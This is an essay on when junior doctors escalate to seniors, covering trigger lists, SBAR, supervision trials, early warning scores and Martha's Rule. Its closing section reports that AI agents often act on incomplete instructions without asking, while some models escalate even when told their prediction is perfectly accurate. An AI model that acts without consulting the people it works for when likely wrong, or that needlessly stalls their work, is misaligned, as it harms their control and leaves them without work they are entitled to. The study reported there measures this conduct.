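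*Learning Out of Hours*, a review of junior doctors' night and weekend work, says that recognising when a case exceeds one's competence is itself a clinical judgement. It cites an earlier review of 33 studies, which found that juniors' ability to manage deteriorating patients depended on their clinical experience, simulation and other teaching, and the supervision available. A new doctor can feel safe asking questions and still not realise that a patient's slightly fast breathing is worth asking about.

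Psychological safety might still help such a doctor indirectly. Juniors who discuss their plans freely, including the ones they feel sure about, find out more often when they are wrong, and this could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. That would take months, and apparently nobody has tested it.

Psychological safety can help an overconfident junior's patients more quickly through other people. A nurse who has watched the patient all evening may see the danger that the junior has missed, and can say so if she feels safe contradicting a doctor. In Lewis Blackman's case, a nurse recorded a much faster heart rate than the chief resident did. Nembhard and Edmondson found that nurses generally feel less safe than doctors, so making nurses feel safer may help these patients more than making the junior feel safer.

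## Do written rules about when to call work?

A consultant's kindness does little to make juniors call when they see no reason to. A trigger list might do more, because it names events after which they must call, even if they think it unnecessary. When four Harvard hospitals introduced one in surgery, failures to call about critical events almost disappeared. But the study was small and had no control group, and a similar scheme at another Boston hospital produced no measurable increase in calls.

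Without a list, juniors and seniors may disagree about what deserves a call. In *When Should a Surgical Resident Call an Attending Surgeon?*, Silverman, Goldfarb and Baker (2008) asked 16 residents and 16 attendings about 34 circumstances. Cardiac arrest and death were the only two in which all 32 agreed that the resident should speak to the attending directly. Most of them may have agreed about many of the others, but the two groups' answers differed significantly. Silverman and colleagues used the attendings' answers to write two lists, one of ten circumstances in which a resident must speak to the attending and one of eight in which a message is enough.

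### What the Harvard hospitals required

CRICO, the malpractice insurer also known as Harvard RMF, brought together the chiefs of surgery at the four hospitals to write their list of triggers. MDedge gives the list, grouped here by type.

| Type of trigger | When the resident had to call |
|---|---|
| Movement | Admission, discharge, a visit to the emergency department, transfer into or out of intensive care |
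| Deterioration | Cardiac arrest, unplanned intubation (insertion of a breathing tube), a new abnormal heart rhythm, unstable circulation, a significant neurological change |
| Treatment | An invasive procedure or operation, an unplanned blood transfusion, a major wound complication, an error that needs treatment |
| Somebody's judgement | Concern on the trainee's part, or a request from a nurse or another doctor to contact the attending |

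Residents had to call at any hour and on any day. CRICO (2021) later set a time limit, generally one hour after examining the patient, and added a patient's request as a reason to call. For a discharge or a transfer out of intensive care, the resident also needs the attending's approval.

The hospitals gave residents a pocket card and periodic reminders. According to Landro (2016), in *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors*, the chiefs told residents that they could call even when it seemed "dumb to call", and asked attendings to take these calls without responding angrily. CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* describes the card's main message, which isn't printed on it, as "if you have to check the card, call the attending."

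Arriaga, ElBardissi and colleagues audited the surgical services before and after these changes, and a blog post, *Communication during surgery. A Harvard study* (timallenmdjd, 2010), reproduces their abstract. The share of critical events that residents did not pass on to attendings fell from 26 of 80 (33%) to 1 of 47 (2%). Gaps in what residents told attendings about weekend patients almost disappeared, and the share of those patients whom no attending had visited for more than 24 hours fell from 61% to 33%. Residents don't control when attendings visit, so the programme must have changed attendings' habits too.

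Contact with an attending changed the patient's care in about a third of cases, which was already the rate in the first audit, before the rule existed. If it stayed at a third afterwards, the extra calls were useful. At the old reporting rate, residents would have reported about 32 of the 47 later events, and attendings would have changed care in about 11. If the 14 or so extra calls had all been pointless, the share that changed care would have dropped to about 23%. The abstract does not separate the two periods, so whether the extra calls were useful remains a guess.

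### Why a rule can work where encouragement does not

Juniors in the first Harvard audit mostly saw no need to call, so encouraging them to call when unsure would probably have made little difference. A trigger list sets out when juniors must call, so they don't have to judge whether a call is needed. The overconfident junior in the invented example would have to call after an unplanned intubation, just as an unsure one would.

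The list also makes calling less embarrassing. A voluntary call suggests that the caller couldn't cope, but when every junior must call after the same event, the consultant can't infer anything about the caller's competence. The rule changes what juniors are blamed for, too. Jolissaint (2016), then a new surgical resident at one of the four hospitals, writes that the department faults residents only for failing to ask when they should have. A clinician quoted in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of research on hospital warning systems, said that "once you call you're protected".

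One trigger on the list lacks this advantage. In CRICO's version, residents should call when a situation "feels more complicated than the trainee can manage". A junior who calls for that reason is admitting what Kennedy's interviewees were afraid to admit, and an overconfident junior won't notice that the trigger applies. It is closer to encouragement than to a rule, but it is still worth having because it gives a worried junior permission to call.

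Removing discretion also forces juniors to make some needless calls. Suppose a hospital has 100 events of one kind in a year. In 80 of them the junior's plan has a 1% chance of being wrong, and in the other 20 it has a 30% chance. Assume that an error is 20 times as bad as a call and that the senior is always right.

| Policy | Calls | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors must always call | 100 | 0 | 100 |
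| Juniors choose, and spot all 20 dangerous events | 20 | 0.8 | 36 |
| Juniors choose, and spot 5 of the 20 | 5 | 5.3 | 111 |

The rule does better here only if juniors spot fewer than about seven of the 20 dangerous events. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to require calls when nearly every event of a kind is dangerous, as with cardiac arrests, or when juniors are bad at telling which events are dangerous. The reason is weaker for something like a routine discharge, although a daytime call about one is much less of a burden than a call at 3 a.m. Requiring AI agents to get approval involves the same trade-off.

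Robroy MacIver, a surgical fellow who commented on the study in The Hospitalist's *Improving Resident Communication*, worried that requiring residents to notify attendings could make them outsiders in their own patients' care. That could happen if the attending takes over after each call, but a rule about when to call doesn't determine who then makes the plan. MacIver suggested keeping residents involved in the diagnosis and treatment that follow.

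### How far to trust the Harvard result

The drop in missed calls from 33% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. The second sample had only 47 events, so the true rate could have been as high as about 11%, but even that would be a large improvement.

The lack of a control group is more serious. Landro dates the study from August 2007 to March 2009, and anything else that changed at the four hospitals during that time could have contributed to the drop in missed calls. New residents start in summer, so if the first audit took place early in one training year and the second late in another, the juniors in the second audit would have been more experienced. But eight months' experience seems unlikely to have removed nearly all the missed calls.

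In the first audit, researchers learned of critical events by asking the residents. If they did so again, a resident who had broken the new rule had a reason not to mention the event. Concealment could explain the whole improvement only if residents hid about 22 events while admitting to one. That seems implausible, but they could have hidden a few. The abstract also gives a total of 211 critical events, but includes only 127 in the main comparison and does not explain the difference.

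Even if the improvement was real, the card may not explain all of it. As part of the same programme, chiefs told residents that calls were welcome and told attendings that they were expected to be civil. The study therefore can't show what a card would achieve in a hospital where consultants still shout. The abstract doesn't report deaths or complications, so it doesn't show that patients did better.

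Residents at Brigham and Women's Hospital, one of the four study hospitals, were still receiving the card in 2016, after the study ended. Ann Smith, a chief resident there, told Landro that it had helped juniors understand that "in fact you must call for help". CRICO's *July Safety Salute* describes the guidelines as still in use, and CRICO was promoting the triggers in 2021. But no later audit of the four hospitals seems to have checked whether residents still make the calls it requires.

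### What happened at other hospitals

Similar lists are now common. The body that accredits US residency programmes requires them to have guidelines on when residents must contact a supervisor, and Penn Medicine's *housestaff escalation protocol* has many of the Harvard triggers, including a trainee's concern. Hospitals have adopted such lists much more often than they have tested them.

The closest thing to a replication was done at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, where supervisors are on call from home at night. Babroudi, Mohanty and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Implementation of an Escalation Protocol for Internal Medicine Trainees*, gave residents a card to attach to their identity badges. The card listed when interns should examine a patient in person, when they should involve a more senior resident, and when residents had to page the supervising doctor. The team also put up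 posters on the wards and told supervisors about the protocol by email and at meetings.

Soon afterwards, 82% of the residents who replied to a survey said they used the protocol at least sometimes. But night residents reported 9.7 notifications per 100 patients, compared with 9.0 before, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of supervisors who wished someone had called them fell from 22% to 10%, but that was only a change from about four people out of 18 to two out of 21.

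This result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence that lists fail. Babroudi and colleagues counted calls only about a month after the protocol began, during the pandemic, when the number and severity of cases were changing. They also counted all notifications, whereas the Harvard audits counted the critical events that nobody had reported. Residents at Tufts could have made more of the important calls and fewer of the others without changing the total.

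At Tufts, 44% of interns surveyed in December 2020 said they feared waking the supervisor, compared with 21% in August 2021. This apparent decline compares different people, because a new group of interns started in July, and fewer than 20 interns replied to each survey.

Evidence from nurses' warning charts suggests that staff often don't call for help when a written rule requires it. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* reports 10,383 audits of patients' records, of which 2,680 showed abnormal signs that required a call. Staff had documented the call in only 26.8% of those cases. They may have made other calls without recording them, but probably not enough to account for the remaining 73.2%.

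Seniors may also dislike the calls. A nurse interviewed for *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* said that a warning score gave her the confidence to demand an immediate review, while another said doctors commonly reacted with "stop calling me". *Communication Between Residents/Fellows and Attending Physicians* (2024), a policy of Stony Brook Medicine in New York, sets rules for attendings too. They must never "criticize, belittle, mock, or question the necessity for calls". Residents can report those who do, and the hospital regularly audits compliance. The ban on ridicule seems right, but attendings should be able to question whether a call was necessary, because juniors also need to learn which calls were not worth making. An attending could perhaps explain this the next day, provided it didn't sound like a complaint.

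### The SUPERB/SAFETY model

The University of Chicago residents who tried colleagues and textbooks before the attending were part of a larger interview project. *Strategies for Effective On-Call Supervision for Internal Medicine Residents* (Farnan, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes what residents and attendings in that project wanted from a night on call. The researchers interviewed 46 residents and 44 attendings within a week of their last call night in 2006, asking about particular decisions and then about ideal supervision. Three researchers agreed on a set of themes from eight transcripts, and one of them applied those themes to the rest.

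Farnan and colleagues arranged the themes into two mnemonics. SUPERB is for the senior:

| What the senior should do | Attendings who raised it | Residents who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| **S**et expectations about when to call | 15 | 26 |
| Treat **U**ncertainty as a reason for contact | 45 | 23 |
| **P**lan a time to talk | 25 | 11 |
| Be **E**asily available | 19 | 29 |
| **R**eassure residents that they can call | 15 | 35 |
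| **B**alance supervision with independence | 22 | 24 |

The 45 must be a mistake, since only 44 attendings took part. Nearly all the attendings thought uncertainty was a reason to call, but only half of the residents mentioned it. Residents talked more about wanting reassurance, which only a third of the attendings mentioned. Both groups could sincerely want more calls while each waited for the other to act.

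SAFETY is a mnemonic for when juniors should call the attending: **S**eek input early, **A**ctive clinical decisions, **F**eeling uncertain, **E**nd-of-life or legal matters, **T**ransitions of care, and **Y**ou need help with the hospital's system or hierarchy. Transitions and end-of-life decisions work like triggers on a list, because a junior can see when they occur. A junior who feels uncertain still has to decide whether to call. One resident was worried about a patient at 1 or 2 a.m. and didn't call, but thought they would have called at 8 p.m. The patient was fine, but the attending said afterwards that the resident should definitely have called.

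Farnan and colleagues report that in pilot testing the mnemonics helped people remember the advice. *SUPERB Safety* (Martin and Farnan, 2013) recommends the model to other hospitals but doesn't report any effect on calls or patients, and nobody seems to have published a trial since. The model is a sensible summary of what doctors at one hospital said would help.

### A script for the call

A junior doctor who decides to call can still handle the call badly. The SBAR script is meant to prevent this by having the caller give the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation, in that order.

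Suppose that at 2 a.m. a man is getting worse four days after bowel surgery. A nervous junior might apologise for the hour, describe the operation and yesterday's temperature, and mention near the end that his blood pressure is a bit low. The consultant, half asleep and unsure what the question is, might suggest more fluid and hang up. With SBAR, the same junior could say:

- **Situation:** "I'm the surgical F2. Mr Hill's blood pressure is 85 over 50 and his heart rate is 125."
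- **Background:** "He had part of his bowel removed four days ago and was well until midnight."
- **Assessment:** "His abdomen is rigid, and a litre of fluid hasn't helped. I think the join in his bowel is leaking."
- **Recommendation:** "I'd like you to come in now. Shall I call the anaesthetist while you're on your way?"

The recommendation is probably the most useful part of SBAR for an embarrassed junior, who may otherwise describe a frightening patient and hope that the consultant offers to come. A clear account can also make more calls worthwhile. Suppose an error is 20 times as bad as making a call, and a muddled account leaves the consultant right only 90% of the time. The junior should then call only when less than 85% sure of their own decision. If SBAR raises the consultant's accuracy to 98%, that threshold rises to 93%, so a junior who is 88% sure should now call.

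SBAR doesn't help a patient if the junior doctor never calls. It could also help an overconfident junior present a wrong diagnosis persuasively, so the actual blood pressure and heart rate matter because they give the consultant a basis for disagreeing. To find out whether SBAR helps patients, researchers have to look at what follows the call, such as how soon the right treatment starts, because counting how many callers include all four parts only measures whether they have learned the script.

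### Unforeseen events and slow decline

No list can name every event that warrants a call, and hospitals tend to respond by adding items. Stony Brook's policy has general triggers for everyone and further lists for each specialty. The neurosurgery list has more than 40 items, including "any acute change in medical condition", which makes many of the others redundant. Few juniors could remember such a list at 3 a.m., and those who look it up are presumably already worried.

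A better way to handle unforeseen events is to require a call about anything the other rules don't cover. Stony Brook's cancer doctors must call about any change in a patient's status that no standard policy covers. They needn't call about a fever in a patient with few white blood cells, because a policy covers it. This rule depends less on the junior's confidence than "call if you are worried" does, although the junior still has to recognise that the situation is new.

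Lowering the numerical limits would catch more patients but could produce too many calls. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* found that 193 of 416 hospital patients (46%) met at least one written trigger within 24 hours, but only 60 had a call. Staff had modified a trigger for 72 patients so that it would not prompt a call. That can be sensible for someone whose blood pressure is always low, but it is also how staff cope with limits that are too sensitive.

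Slow decline is harder to catch, because a patient can get much worse without crossing any single limit. These invented readings show how this could happen under the limits in Stony Brook's policy:

| Time | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Breaths per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 82 | 132 | 16 |
| 11 p.m. | 96 | 118 | 20 |
| 2 a.m. | 112 | 105 | 24 |
| 5 a.m. | 126 | 93 | 27 |
| Limit for a call | above 130 | below 90 | above 28 |

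Anyone who reads down the columns can see that this patient is in trouble, but a junior who checks only the latest row against the limits has no numerical reason to call. A nurse recorded Lewis Blackman's heart rate as 126 on Sunday evening, which would also have been just below Stony Brook's adult limit. Stony Brook's trigger for staff concern could have prompted a call, and so could CRICO's trigger for a patient's request, if the hospital had counted his mother's request as his.

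Early warning scores, which add up several small abnormalities, can catch some of these patients. A planned call could catch others, because it doesn't depend on a reading crossing a limit or on anyone feeling worried. One Chicago attending told residents to call if they needed anything, and said he would page them between 9 and 10 p.m. if they hadn't called. If the resident reads out the evening's figures in order, the attending may notice a trend the resident has missed, and can arrange another call at 2 a.m.

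## Does it help if a senior is already there, or if others can call?

Trigger lists and planned calls still depend on a junior doctor picking up the phone. Hospitals can depend less on juniors calling by keeping a senior clinician in the building at night, or by letting nurses, patients and families call for help. Juniors seem to ask more when a senior is on site, but the best-known randomised trials of closer supervision found no clear benefit to patients. When nurses, patients and families can call, they do find patients who need more treatment, including many whose charts would not have prompted a call, although nobody knows how many lives this has saved.

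### An attending in the building all night

Until July 2010, junior doctors working nights at a 570-bed American teaching hospital were told to contact the attending, who was at home with a pager, only if a patient's condition changed in a major way. From then on, the hospital kept an attending on site for each 12-hour night shift. This attending had to see every new intensive care patient within two hours and supervise the care of anyone who got much worse. The attending also admitted some patients and taught the juniors for half an hour each night.

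In *Effects of increased overnight supervision on resident education, decision‐making, and autonomy*, Haber and colleagues (2012) surveyed juniors about their nights before and after the change. Roughly half of those asked replied, giving 43 responses about the old system and 53 about the new one. Juniors rated how often they contacted seniors from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and their agreement with reasons not to call from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

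| | Attending at home | Attending on site |
|---|---|---|
| Contact when a patient had an adverse event | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| Contact before an invasive test | 1.75 | 2.76 |
| Contact before starting a drug to raise blood pressure | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| Reason not to call: no clear attending to contact | 2.97 | 1.96 |
| Reason not to call: fear of waking the attending | 3.26 | 2.72 |
| Reason not to call: fear of revealing gaps in knowledge | 2.26 | 2.25 |
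| Reason not to call: it won't change the outcome | 3.26 | 3.21 |

The juniors reported more contact with attendings, though still little before most tests and treatments. They also turned less often to the on-call resident, which is probably an improvement if that colleague knew little more than they did. Some of the extra contact was required, because patients who need drugs to raise their blood pressure usually go to intensive care, where the attending now had to see new arrivals. The juniors also described the old system from memory, and nobody checked their answers about either system against a record of calls.

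Having an attending on site mainly removed practical reasons for not calling. Juniors knew whom to contact and worried less about waking them. That worry fell by only half a point, which is odd given that the attending was on shift, but juniors may have been thinking of attendings in general. The belief that a call wouldn't affect the outcome hardly changed, so an attending who waits in an office for questions will do little for the patients of an overconfident junior. The compulsory visits could help those patients because they happen however sure the junior feels.

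### Two randomised trials

In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (2013), Kerlin and colleagues tested whether a senior's presence improves outcomes. For a year, they randomly assigned each week of nights in a Philadelphia intensive care unit to have either an intensivist (a senior specialist in intensive care) on the unit all night or the daytime intensivist available by phone. Residents were on the unit in both cases.

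Among the trial's 1,598 patients, those admitted in weeks with an intensivist on site at night did not leave intensive care any sooner than the others, and they were about as likely to die there (relative risk 1.07, plausible range 0.90 to 1.28). A night-time intensivist is therefore unlikely to have prevented more than about a tenth of the deaths on this unit.

Finn and colleagues (2018) studied closer daytime supervision in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*. At Massachusetts General Hospital, 22 attendings each worked under two arrangements in random order: joining the juniors' rounds on patients already in the hospital, or staying away from those rounds but remaining available. The researchers found 91.1 errors per thousand patient days when attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they didn't. That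 is 15% fewer errors, but chance could explain the difference, and the plausible range runs from about a third fewer to a tenth more.

Neither trial found a statistically significant effect. Kerlin's trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect in that unit, but Finn's results are still compatible with a reduction in errors large enough to matter to any hospital.

Neither trial compared supervision with no supervision. In Philadelphia, the juniors could phone an intensivist in every week of the trial, so the researchers measured only the added effect of having one on the unit. Suppose that 120 patients would die in a year if the juniors had no senior to ask at night, and that a senior's advice could save 20 of them. If advice by phone already saves 15, then 105 die, and a senior on the unit could save at most five more. Saving those five would cut deaths by about 5%, which is an important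 reduction but too small for a trial of this size to detect.

Intensive care patients are also watched unusually closely. Each nurse has only one or two of them, and monitors record heart rate and oxygen continuously. On a general ward, a nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every four or six hours, and one new doctor may cover several wards. A senior who walked round those wards at midnight would have more unnoticed problems to find. Apparently nobody has run an equivalent trial on general wards, so the null results are weak evidence about the patients for whom hesitation probably matters most.

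### What constant presence does to learning

In Finn's trial, interns spoke for an average of 55 minutes when an attending joined the round, compared with 64 minutes otherwise, although the rounds took about as long either way. Only 72% of interns felt autonomous with the attending there, compared with 91% without. Among the more senior residents, who normally lead these rounds, 58% felt autonomous with the attending there and 97% without. All of the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they had joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they had not, even though errors had not clearly fallen.

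In Haber and colleagues' study, by contrast, juniors felt about as autonomous with an attending in the building (4.45 out of 5) as they had with one at home (4.35). The most likely explanation is that the overnight attending left them to run most of the night. An attending on a round, however, hears each plan as the junior makes it, and few attendings can keep quiet when they would do something different. Haber and colleagues also point out that most of the overnight attendings had recently been residents at the same hospital, so they understood why juniors want to decide for themselves. A hospital that wants both safety and independence might therefore keep the senior nearby but out of the room, and have the junior propose a plan before the senior offers one.

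However, neither study tested whether the juniors became better doctors, which is different from whether they felt autonomous. Any damage to their training would appear years later, when they were seniors and probably working elsewhere, so a year-long trial in one hospital could not detect it. Close supervision may also teach some things better. An overconfident junior would probably learn most from visits they would never have requested, because that is when a senior finds mistakes the junior has not noticed.

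### Adding up small abnormalities

Hospitals can also make more people responsible for raising the alarm. Early warning scores help nurses do this, because each total comes with instructions. Most NHS hospitals use the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) for adults. A nurse scores the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and alertness from 0 (normal) to 3 (very abnormal), and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

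The invented patient who declined all night without crossing any of Stony Brook's limits shows what the score adds. Suppose the patient is alert and breathing ordinary air, with a normal temperature and oxygen level. The points are in brackets.

| Time | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Breaths per minute | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 82 (0) | 132 (0) | 16 (0) | 0 |
| 11 p.m. | 96 (1) | 118 (0) | 20 (0) | 1 |
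| 2 a.m. | 112 (2) | 105 (1) | 24 (2) | 5 |
| 5 a.m. | 126 (2) | 93 (2) | 27 (3) | 7 |

At a score of 5, the nurse should ask for an urgent review by someone trained to assess acutely ill patients. At 7, the nurse should tell a registrar or more senior doctor and request an emergency review by a team with critical care skills. The score would therefore have prompted a review at 2 a.m.

Under-escalation is still possible at 5, because the person who comes is often the ward's junior doctor, who then has to decide whether to call anyone else. The instructions leave that decision to the junior until this patient reaches 7, and by then another three hours have passed.

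### A team that anyone on the ward can summon

Staff can call a rapid response team to a deteriorating patient without going through the patient's own doctors. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) describes MERIT, the largest randomised trial of such teams. The researchers randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff could call the team for specific abnormal signs, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, or because they were seriously worried about a patient.

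Over six months, staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per thousand admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care together affected 5.3 patients per thousand admissions in the hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that staff in the hospitals with teams had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. MERIT is therefore good evidence about what happens when a hospital sets up a team and tells staff about it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if staff used the team as intended. Six months may also have been too short for habits to change.

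Later evidence is more encouraging. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) combined 29 studies and found that hospitals with rapid response teams had about a third fewer cardiac arrests among adults and 13% fewer deaths. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so other improvements over the same years could explain part of the difference.

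An extra caller helps by bringing a separate opinion. If a junior misses 20% of dangerous cases and a nurse independently misses 30%, together they will miss only 6%. But their opinions are rarely independent. A nurse the doctor has just reassured will be less worried, and a junior who is told the pain is only gas may look less carefully. Lewis Blackman's nurses and doctors seem to have reassured one another in this way for more than a day.

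Hierarchy also makes staff slow to call emergency teams, which are meant to let them bypass it. *A call for better doctor-nurse collaboration* (2020) reports interviews with 10 junior doctors and 14 nurses at the Singapore hospital with the country's most established emergency team. They considered how ill the patient was and whether the patient's own doctors could cope, but "unspoken rules" about rank also strongly influenced whom they called. Nurses said they had to assemble "convincing" evidence before a junior doctor would come to see a patient in early decline. Juniors hold themselves to a similar standard before ringing a consultant.

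A junior who calls the team instead of the consultant may still face embarrassment, because the consultant will find out in the morning and could think the junior went over their head.

### South Carolina's law

Patients and families have less to fear from the hierarchy, because they don't depend on consultants for references. But they may not know whom to ask for. Helen Haskell, for example, mistook the chief resident for a senior doctor. South Carolina's Lewis Blackman Hospital Patient Safety Act, passed in 2005, requires clinical staff to wear badges that give their job or trainee title in words an ordinary person can understand. Hospitals must also explain in writing that trainees may be involved in a patient's care.

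If a patient asks a nurse to call the attending, the nurse must place the call. Patients who want to speak to the attending themselves can get the number and help with dialling. Hospitals must also provide a way to get prompt help with a medical concern at any hour. The nurse and the junior therefore have no right to decide that the request isn't worth passing on, which seems to be what happened to Haskell's request.

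However, the law leaves the final decision with the patient's own attending, who may give the same reassurance by phone that the junior has already given in person. No one seems to have published an evaluation of whether patients in South Carolina use these rights or do better because of them.

### Martha's Rule

In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, families and staff call for a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and staff are not responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after injuring her pancreas in a bicycle accident. Her parents had repeatedly told the hospital that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

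Callers had used the scheme 19,177 times since September 2024 by July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a summary of the official data by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that 5,660 of those calls (30%) concerned acute deterioration. Staff moved the patient to intensive, enhanced or specialist care after 749 of these 5,660 calls, and changed the treatment in some other way after 2,683. So about 18% of all calls led to a change in care for a patient who was getting worse.

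The headline of Luck (2026), *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, treats transfers of this kind as lives that the scheme may have saved. But some of these patients would have recovered on the ward, and the ward team would have noticed others an hour later and transferred them anyway. Without a comparison with similar patients for whom nobody rang, the data can't show how many survived because of the call.

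A more detailed breakdown, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), shows who was calling up to that month:

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Families made most of the calls and found most of the deteriorating patients, although staff calls were twice as likely to identify one. The staff calls are perhaps the most striking, because staff could already ring the patient's doctors. Martha's parents told Luck that the number of such calls is "clear evidence" of hierarchy and of some doctors' resistance to challenge. Both probably play a part, but a nurse may also ring because the only registrar is in theatre. The published figures don't include the reasons for staff calls or separate junior doctors from nurses.

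NHS England also asked hospitals for the patient's early warning score before each call about deterioration. Of the 2,255 calls with a recorded score, 1,816 (81%) were about patients whose score would not have triggered a review. Yet 1,248 of those calls (69%) led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Relatives and staff can therefore spot trouble that the score doesn't reflect, such as a child who is quieter than usual. This doesn't mean that the scores miss four-fifths of deteriorating patients, because staff usually respond to a high score, and the family then has no reason to call, so those patients aren't counted here.

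The other 439 calls are harder to excuse because the score was already high enough to prompt a review, yet someone still felt the need to ring another team. In 82% of these cases, the review led to a transfer or a change in treatment. These patients needed somebody to act on the warning the hospital already had, so better detection would not have helped them.

The daily question depends less on courage because, like a consultant's planned call at 10 p.m., it lets a worried person speak up without interrupting anyone. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the cases of deterioration, and in 448 (24%) the answer prompted the call. Four-fifths of those calls changed the patient's care.

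Helplines work best for people who know about them and have someone at the bedside. A survey in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) found that 32% of the public had heard of the scheme, and that people with more education were four times as likely to know of it. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language. An elderly patient who is too confused to ring and has no visitors still depends entirely on the nurse and the junior doctor.

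### False alarms, alarm fatigue and lost sleep

Letting more people call also brings more calls that don't help anyone. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse writes that their hospital had run a similar line for six years and normally received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient. As the national scheme became better known, more people rang to complain or ask about waiting times. The nurse supports the scheme but wants separate routes for these problems and more support for the staff who take difficult calls.

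Martha's mother, Merope Mills, said in NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) that the process "is not being overused". The national figures mostly support her. In July 2026, the 221 hospital sites averaged between seven and eight calls each, or about one every four days. Of the calls up to March that were not about deterioration, 37% raised other clinical concerns, such as delayed tests or problems with medication, and only 11% were non-clinical. But despite this low average, a few hospitals could still be receiving far more calls than they can handle, and the nurse may well work in one of them.

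Hospital monitors show what can happen when alerts become too frequent. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive care beds for a month. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Staff who hear hundreds of false alarms develop alarm fatigue, which means they react more slowly to all alarms or switch them off. The monitor that Lewis Blackman's nurse turned off had raised a true alarm.

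A more sensitive alarm can leave patients worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 patients deteriorate in every 1,000 patient nights, and a hospital can choose a higher or lower warning score as the trigger for a call.

| | Higher trigger level | Lower trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients found | 16 | 18 |
| False alarms | 98 | 294 |
| Total calls | 114 | 312 |
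| Share of calls that are right | 14% | 6% |

At the higher level, six in seven calls are false alarms, but the calls are still worth making if missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a needless call. The lower level finds two more patients but adds 198 calls, or 99 for each extra patient, which is far too many by the same weighting. If the extra false alarms tire staff so much that they respond properly to only 80% of calls, they will help about 14 deteriorating patients, fewer than before.

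Juniors may also worry that a 3 a.m. call will tire the consultant and harm the next day's patients. *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan et al., 2015) compared almost 39,000 patients in Ontario. Of those whose surgeon had treated patients after midnight, 22.2% died, had complications or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 22.4% of the others. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that tiredness is harmless, because the most exhausted surgeons may have postponed their operations. An earlier Boston study (Rothschild et al., 2009) found more complications when surgeons who had operated at night had less than about six hours in which to sleep.

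Much of this burden depends on who takes the call. Martha's Rule calls usually go to clinicians already on shift, and calling an overnight attending doesn't wake someone at home, although the hospital has to pay for the shift and do without that doctor the next day. Suppose an error is 20 times as bad as waking a consultant at home, but 100 times as bad as asking an attending down the corridor. A junior should then call the consultant when less than 95% sure of a plan, and ask the attending when less than 99% sure. At 97%, the junior should ask the attending but not wake the consultant.

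## Do AI agents escalate too little?

Some AI agents escalate too little and others too much, even when they run on closely related models. Under-escalation is clearest when users give incomplete instructions. In 2026 tests of such cases, most agents rarely asked for clarification, and they were barely more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. Most of these tests count how often an agent asks, and only a few show whether it failed to notice a problem or noticed it and carried on.

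### Eight models choose between acting and asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions people had already made. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

Each trial had two turns. The model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how reliable such a prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to see how high it had to be before each model implemented its prediction rather than escalating.

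They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This "implicit threshold" is the call threshold that the model's behaviour implies. A model with a low value acts even when it is quite likely to be wrong. (The paper's introduction gives the direction the other way round, but its formula and results use this one.)

| Model | Implicit threshold |
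|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A value above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both come from OpenAI, but their thresholds are 38 points apart.

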